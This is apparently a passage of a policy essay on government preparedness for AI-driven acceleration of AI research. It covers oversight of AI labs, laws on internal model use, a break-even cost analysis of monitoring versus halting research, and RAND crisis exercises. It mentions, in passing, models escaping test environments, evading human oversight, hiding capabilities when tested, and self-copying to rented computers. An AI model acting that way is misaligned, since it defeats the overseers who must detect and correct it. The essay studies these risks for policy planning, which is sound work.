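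2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer applies during training, before the 30-day review, which begins only when a model is nearly ready for release. An outside auditor might notice if AI had begun to speed up a company's research sharply, but the auditor's reports go to the company's own board. A company could see its research accelerate tenfold, tell its auditor and directors, and keep every promise in the accord without informing the government. The four layers don't require it to slow down either.

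Recent incidents are enough to explain the accord without invoking an intelligence explosion. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models getting outside their test environments. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reads the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to those failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the accord leaves room for later laws.

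Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Whether the accord is enough for now depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress stays roughly steady, officials can see how self-regulation works and legislate in a few years. If it might speed up within a year or two, they may not get that chance, and it would be strange to stop at an accord that postpones the question of law.

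Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Involving the head of the intelligence agencies could help a government detect rapid progress at home or in China. But the force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't require companies to disclose anything.

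### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A country that expected an intelligence explosion would have unusually strong reasons to talk to its main rival, since each side might take risks to avoid falling behind. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

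An incident channel is useful if an AI system attacks infrastructure in one country and the attack looks like a deliberate act by the other. That could happen at today's pace of AI progress. The channel would be even more useful during an intelligence explosion, when officials would have less time to work out what had happened, but neither government has publicly linked it to automated AI research.

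Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States "in a deep second position". After the talks he said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

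"Under human control" could become a serious commitment if it meant, for instance, that neither country would let AI choose the direction of AI research without people approving each step. It could also mean only that a person is nominally in charge. The talks would pass the test if the two governments agreed on a sign of acceleration that each would report to the other, and on some way to check. So far they have agreed on a channel but not on what to report through it.

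### Whether the laws reach inside the laboratory

An intelligence explosion would begin with AI that companies use internally, perhaps months before customers saw any of it. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would therefore not cover the start. California, New York and the EU have adopted rules for the most capable models, but they differ on whether those rules apply before release.

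| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
| Training computation that brings a model in | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| AI used inside the company | Covers catastrophic risk from internal use | Largely follows California | Purely internal models may fall outside |
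| Automated AI research | Not named as a separate risk | Not named as a separate risk | Named as a capability to consider |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk of a model getting around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. California's legislators evidently understood that a model could be dangerous before its release, and their law comes closer to passing the test than anything the federal government has done.

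But the law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Faster research alone doesn't count. A company whose progress had sped up tenfold would have to mention this only if it judged that the speedup contributed to such a risk. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't use them to follow the trend.

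New York's legislature passed a somewhat different bill in 2025, and the state then agreed to rewrite it to model it on California's law. The rewritten version should therefore treat internal use similarly, though companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. This is the clearest official recognition of the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, but it is in an appendix that far fewer people have read than von der Leyen's speech. The AI Act behind the code also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. One of the Act's recitals suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is exempt if it isn't essential to a product or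 service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model which only designs its successors meets that description, though a regulator could answer that the successors are products and the model is essential to them.

A more basic weakness of all three sets of rules is that they identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them. Jared Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests that frontier models may already be falling below the American thresholds. A software-driven explosion would make the problem much worse. If software efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take a tenth as many in about 25 months. At ten times that pace, the same drop would take about two and a half months. California's officials review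 the definition once a year, which suits the slower pace much better than the faster one.

The state laws also face federal opposition. A December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the federal government to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy, in the name of American dominance in AI. If a challenge to SB 53 succeeded, the United States would lose one of its few legal duties concerning AI that companies use internally.

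### Whose interests the talk serves

Some critics think governments should pay less attention to superintelligence. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema from December 2025, the academic James O'Sullivan argues that stories about superintelligence are a way of exercising power today. They make one future look inevitable and portray the companies building AI as the only ones competent to manage it. Meanwhile, he argues, legislators spend less time on existing harms, such as biased automated decisions, surveillance and the treatment of the low-paid workers who label data.

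The US government's conduct since September 2026 supports a good part of this. It adopted "superintelligence", the companies' grandest word for their product, and used it constantly, including on a website promoting exports and data centres. Yet it required almost nothing of the companies and left them to police themselves. This is close to what O'Sullivan warned about.

It is less clear that the hypothesis is to blame. The order used the word "superintelligence" but left out the idea that makes it alarming. Officials who expected runaway acceleration in AI research would have had strong reasons to demand information from the companies, and the companies would have had more to lose. O'Sullivan's objection is therefore stronger against using "superintelligence" as a slogan than against investigating whether automated research could accelerate.

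Cole Donovan (2025), who once worked in the White House science office, makes a related case in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, comparing the promises about superintelligence with those made for fusion energy. He disputes the common defence of bold forecasts, that everyone can move on if they fail, because the money will be gone by then. Governments may have cut spending on clean energy, education and climate monitoring because they expected a machine to solve those problems later, and appeals to national security will have helped the cuts overcome the usual objections.

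The essay's dismissal of current systems as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math" aged badly, since AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than a year later. But its point about costs doesn't depend on how good the systems are. It applies to anyone who uses a possible intelligence explosion as a reason to stop funding something else, and people who believe in the explosion should accept it too. If superintelligence might come in two years or in forty, a country will still need its climate data in the meantime. Donovan also complains that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence. That complaint has some force, because the US government has yet to publish a definition of its own term.

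The claim about distraction is partly empirical, and the record doesn't show that attention to future harms simply comes at the expense of present ones. Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, he signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots meant partly to protect children. The clause on hacking in the September accord also came from incidents that had already happened. But California is only one state, with a large staff and an unusual interest in technology, and a smaller legislature might have had time for only one of the two bills. Comparing what legislatures dropped when they took up frontier AI would test O'Sullivan's claim more fairly than counting how often their members say "superintelligence".

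## Deciding what to do while the question is open

A government that can't tell whether an intelligence explosion is coming still has to choose a policy, even if it chooses to keep the present one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave a government unprepared or even unable to reduce the harm, for instance if AI's abilities leap suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the passage in its advice on state policy.

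Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A legislature can limit that damage by giving each measure an expiry date, but it can't recover the time it loses by waiting. This is a reason to act early on cheap measures, though expensive ones need a stronger case.

### The break-even probability

Officials don't have to agree on how likely a disaster is. They only have to agree on whether it is likely enough to justify a particular measure. Suppose the measure costs C, the disaster would cause a loss of L, and the measure would prevent a share e of that loss. If the disaster has a probability p without the measure, the expected benefit is p × e × L. The measure is worth its cost when this exceeds C, so the break-even probability is:

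p* = C ÷ (eL)

The table applies this to an invented disaster that would cost $5 trillion.

| | Monitoring AI research | Halting AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Share of the loss it prevents | 2% | 20% |
| Saving if the disaster were certain | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Break-even probability | 5% | 50% |
| Average result at a 20% probability | $15 billion gain | $300 billion loss |

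Officials who put the chance of the disaster at 10, 20 or 40 percent should all support monitoring and oppose the halt. It is therefore a mistake to reject a reporting rule because the evidence wouldn't justify a ban, or to treat support for monitoring as a step towards supporting a ban.

In the formula, p is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability of an intelligence explosion unless an explosion would be certain to cause the loss. If a minister accepts Ege Erdil's 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 and thinks an explosion would have a one-in-four chance of causing the loss, p is 5 percent and monitoring just breaks even.

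Monitoring can also change the case for a halt. Suppose the disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening, and monitoring would produce a warning 80 percent of the time if the disaster was coming and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. A warning would raise the probability of disaster to about 67 percent, enough to justify the halt. A government that halted research only after a warning would gain about $40 billion on average, before paying for the monitoring.

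But this assumes that a late halt works as well as an early one. If the delay reduces the share of the loss that a halt prevents from 20 to 10 percent, the break-even probability rises to 100 percent, and no uncertain warning would justify ordering the halt. A late halt would lose more of its value in a faster takeoff.

### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Every figure in those examples is invented, and changing them can change the results a lot. If monitoring prevents 0.2 percent of the loss instead of 2 percent, its break-even probability rises from 5 to 50 percent. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would give a better estimate of L, but it wouldn't show how much of the loss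 a reporting rule would prevent, which is probably the hardest number to estimate.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose listing many different AI crises and asking which government capabilities would help in most of them, rather than starting from probabilities. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the country's preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The national risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead.

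In their pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while the ability to contain deployed AI qualified in 32 percent. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, so they treat the ranking as an illustration. Their method also still depends partly on forecasting, because whoever chooses the scenarios decides which dangers count most. They note that 12 of 15 American planning scenarios from an earlier exercise concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

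Some losses have no agreed price. If a government values a life at $10 million, a disaster that killed 500,000 people would account for the whole $5 trillion, but there is no comparable figure for the loss of self-government. An adviser can instead use the formula to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify the halt. At a probability of 10 percent, the halt is worth its cost only if the loss exceeds $25 trillion. Whether a permanent loss of democratic control would be worse than that is a political judgement, and the adviser should put it to the minister explicitly rather than leave it implicit in the value chosen for L.

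A measure can also do harm. If the monitoring system had a 1 percent chance of leaking research secrets worth $500 billion to a hostile state, its expected cost would rise by $5 billion and its break-even probability would double to 10 percent. A halt could delay medical treatments, and that harm should be counted against it. If a halt in one country let a less careful rival take the lead, it could also increase the expected loss, and a higher probability of disaster would then strengthen the case against the halt.

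The harm from concentrated power is harder to measure. An official who can pause AI research can also decide who gets to do it, and might favour one company, as Chan and colleagues warn. A time limit and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this danger, but an appeal that took a year would do little to help a company during an intelligence explosion.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Critics also object that this kind of reasoning can justify anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks a passer-by for a wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. However unlikely the promise seems, the stranger can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

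The break-even formula has the same weakness. At odds of one in a billion, the formula would still justify the $500 billion halt if the loss were $2.5 sextillion, roughly 20 million times the world's annual output. Someone could reach a figure like that by counting all the people who might live in the distant future. A minister has good reason to distrust such an argument, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion, and whether the halt is justified depends on which it is.

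The objection is weak when the probability is several percent. Monitoring broke even at 5 percent with a loss of $5 trillion, which is a few percent of the world's annual output and doesn't depend on counting distant generations. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Even that probability would justify the monitoring if the loss were above about $66 trillion, which is less than a year of world output and far less than the loss from extinction. An adviser can check for Pascal's mugging by limiting L to losses that people alive today would suffer. If the measure is then no longer worth its cost, the minister should know that the case for it depends on the distant future.

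### What the main proposals would do

Chan and colleagues give governments three priorities, the first of which is to learn how far AI companies have automated their research. They suggest that companies report how much AI contributes to their research, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Companies would also explain who approves wider internal use of a new model and disclose incidents involving internal systems. Governments could require outside evaluators to test models before companies use them internally, or place auditors inside the companies, much as American regulators do with nuclear plants and banks.

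The second priority is the ability to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. A government could allow companies to scale up automated research further only if they have adequate safeguards, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could also arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research jobs, and require companies to run some systems on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare such measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Developing the ability to pause research costs far less than pausing it, so a minister who thinks a halt is unjustified today can still support the legal and technical work that would make one possible.

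Adaptation, the third priority, covers emergency plans, safe use of AI within government, defences against engineered diseases and checks on how officials use AI. Much of this would be useful even if AI progress stayed steady.

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments on security, has published several strategies for dealing with the same uncertainty. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six broad strategies and recommend beginning with "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking whichever future arrives. In the formula, a measure that brings benefits of B even without a disaster has a break-even probability of (C − B) ÷ (eL). If monitoring also saved $2 billion by, say, catching faulty products, its break-even probability would fall from 5 to 3 percent. It would be a no-regret step only if these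 other benefits reached $5 billion, so an adviser who uses the label should be able to say what the benefits are.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on Cold War ideas in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that countries will race, and perhaps fight, because each believes that the first to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage. They propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy explicitly aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. This makes it easier to adopt without an agreement with China, but it offers little protection if the main danger is losing control of AI developed at home.

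RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, from September 2026, would keep as many options open as possible (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). The United States would invest in AI safety, in preparing society for disruption, and in tools for tracking AI progress at home and abroad. It would also overhaul its security agencies and write crisis plans. Later it could choose among seven strategies, including dominance, joint development with China, a worldwide moratorium and, if everything else fails, settlements hardened against AI. The right choice depends on uncertainties such as how close the danger is and whether countries can agree on restraint.

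Keeping options open fits the evidence dilemma well, but the options can interfere with one another. For example, one of the seven strategies involves preparing to destroy foreign AI programmes, which would probably make China less willing to develop AI jointly. A government that keeps its options open can also put off choosing indefinitely, unless it says when each option will close.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* they favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it whatever its source. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences for likely targets of attack. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because relying on them would create single points of failure. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough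 to base policy on it.

Resilience helps against dangers that nobody predicted. But it works best when harm arrives slowly enough for people to learn from it, and an intelligence explosion would leave them much less time to do so. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Chan and colleagues on much of what to do first, including incident reporting. They disagree most sharply over whether governments should prepare to restrict AI development, so a minister can start on reporting and defences before settling that dispute.

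*The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, an essay on policy between AGI and superintelligence, argues that specific rules for superintelligence are premature because too little is known about it. It recommends cushioning AI's effects on jobs and strengthening governments' ability to understand AI, since it might be too late to build that ability once the need becomes obvious. The advice is sensible, but the essay sets aside the possibility of a rapid intelligence explosion, which could leave too little time to draft the rules later.

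### What players did in RAND's exercises

RAND has also studied how people might respond in a crisis, through its "Day After AGI" exercises. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, and Girven, who works on them, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. Each exercise lasts two hours. Between 10 and 16 players usually take the roles of the president's senior security officials, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, learn how it has developed, and recommend again.

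*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the scenario with 50 players in total. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Only the fourth group was made up entirely of people with government experience, so the results mostly show what analysts do when they play officials.

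The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players didn't know who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan, but if it was an AI acting by itself, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, and they didn't learn until the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were to blame.

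Players in every group wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do so selectively. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing and some way to counterattack the AI, with suggestions ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They described several steps as no-regret, including better cyberdefences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolation fits that description less well, because cutting off a data centre by mistake could interrupt services that people depend on.

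Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe a game closer to the question of sudden superintelligence. In six runs, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI, and asked for government support. The players struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true. Those who worried most about China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder Chinese progress, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

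Other scenarios exposed similar gaps. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants most wanted early warning and biological surveillance capabilities. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption. Players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could cope.

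The exercises offer some evidence of what officials would lack in such crises, but none that the crises will happen, because RAND wrote them into the scenarios. The players could also ask for new capabilities without paying for them, and RAND invited some players because they were already interested in AI. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario after giving players some of the capabilities they requested. That could be especially useful for estimating e in the break-even formula, because it would give at least a rough idea of how much each capability helps.

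Chan and colleagues also recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Such a game could begin with a company reporting that its research had doubled in speed, then skip ahead two months, when the research is going ten times as fast. In the first round, players would have to decide whether to act on evidence that might be a measurement error.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A government can avoid some of that argument during a crisis by deciding beforehand what evidence would lead to what action. Researchers call this an if-then commitment. For example, if a test shows a specified dangerous capability, the developer must strengthen its security before continuing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that, apart from the work of designing and running the tests, these commitments needn't slow AI development unless the condition is met. People who disagree about whether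 an intelligence explosion will happen can therefore agree on a commitment, since the doubters expect its condition never to be met.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces AI companies' use of such thresholds to the 2024 summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing these risks in 2025. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds that the companies' thresholds are poorly defined and their frameworks generally don't specify the tests needed to detect when a model has crossed them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Models have also become better at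 recognising when they are being tested, so a dangerous capability could stay hidden until a company puts the model to use.

A trigger for government safeguards against an intelligence explosion would have to come early. In Chan and colleagues' central example, the pace of AI progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation, reaches five times its starting level after about 15 months, and reaches ten times after about 17. If the doubling triggered a safeguard that takes six months to put in place, the safeguard would be ready before the tenfold pace. If the government waited for the fivefold pace, the safeguard would be about four months late.

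Early triggers are also easier to dispute. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so it would be unclear whether a law that referred only to "a doubling of the pace" had already taken effect. The table shows how a hypothetical trigger could avoid this ambiguity.

| | Easy to ignore | Hard to ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Significant acceleration | Three times the 2025 pace on a named index, by a fixed method |
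| Who checks | The company | An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models |
| Who acts | Relevant authorities | A named regulator, within seven days |
| What happens | Consultation | Companies stop enlarging automated research unless the minister publishes reasons to let them continue |
| When it ends | Not stated | After 90 days, unless the legislature renews it |

The fourth row matters most. If an official has to order a pause, delay favours the company, and an official who fears blame for a false alarm can ask for more evidence. If the pause starts automatically, the official has to justify cancelling it. Lyman Briggs did not have to justify inaction in 1941, when he left Britain's findings on the atomic bomb in his safe.

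Monitoring is worth less when nobody has a duty to act on it. If it is useful only because a government responds to its results, and there is an even chance that the government won't, the measure prevents half as much of the loss on average, and its break-even probability doubles from 5 to 10 percent. If nobody will respond at all, no probability of disaster justifies paying for it. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a check that any ministry could run now, which is to ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and what law would let it order a shutdown.

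Competition can make even a well-written trigger hard to honor. Mengesha and colleagues observe that without outside verification and enforcement, the pressure to keep up with rivals tends to overcome voluntary restraint. A company or country that expects its rivals to ignore a threshold has a reason to ignore it too. Each would need a way to check that the others had stopped, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to fund verification research before there is an agreement to verify.

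Waiting also makes agreement harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some solutions are available only while nobody knows who will gain power from AGI. If two companies each think they might be behind when the trigger is reached, both have a reason to accept a rule that makes the leader pause. Once one is clearly ahead, it has a reason to refuse.
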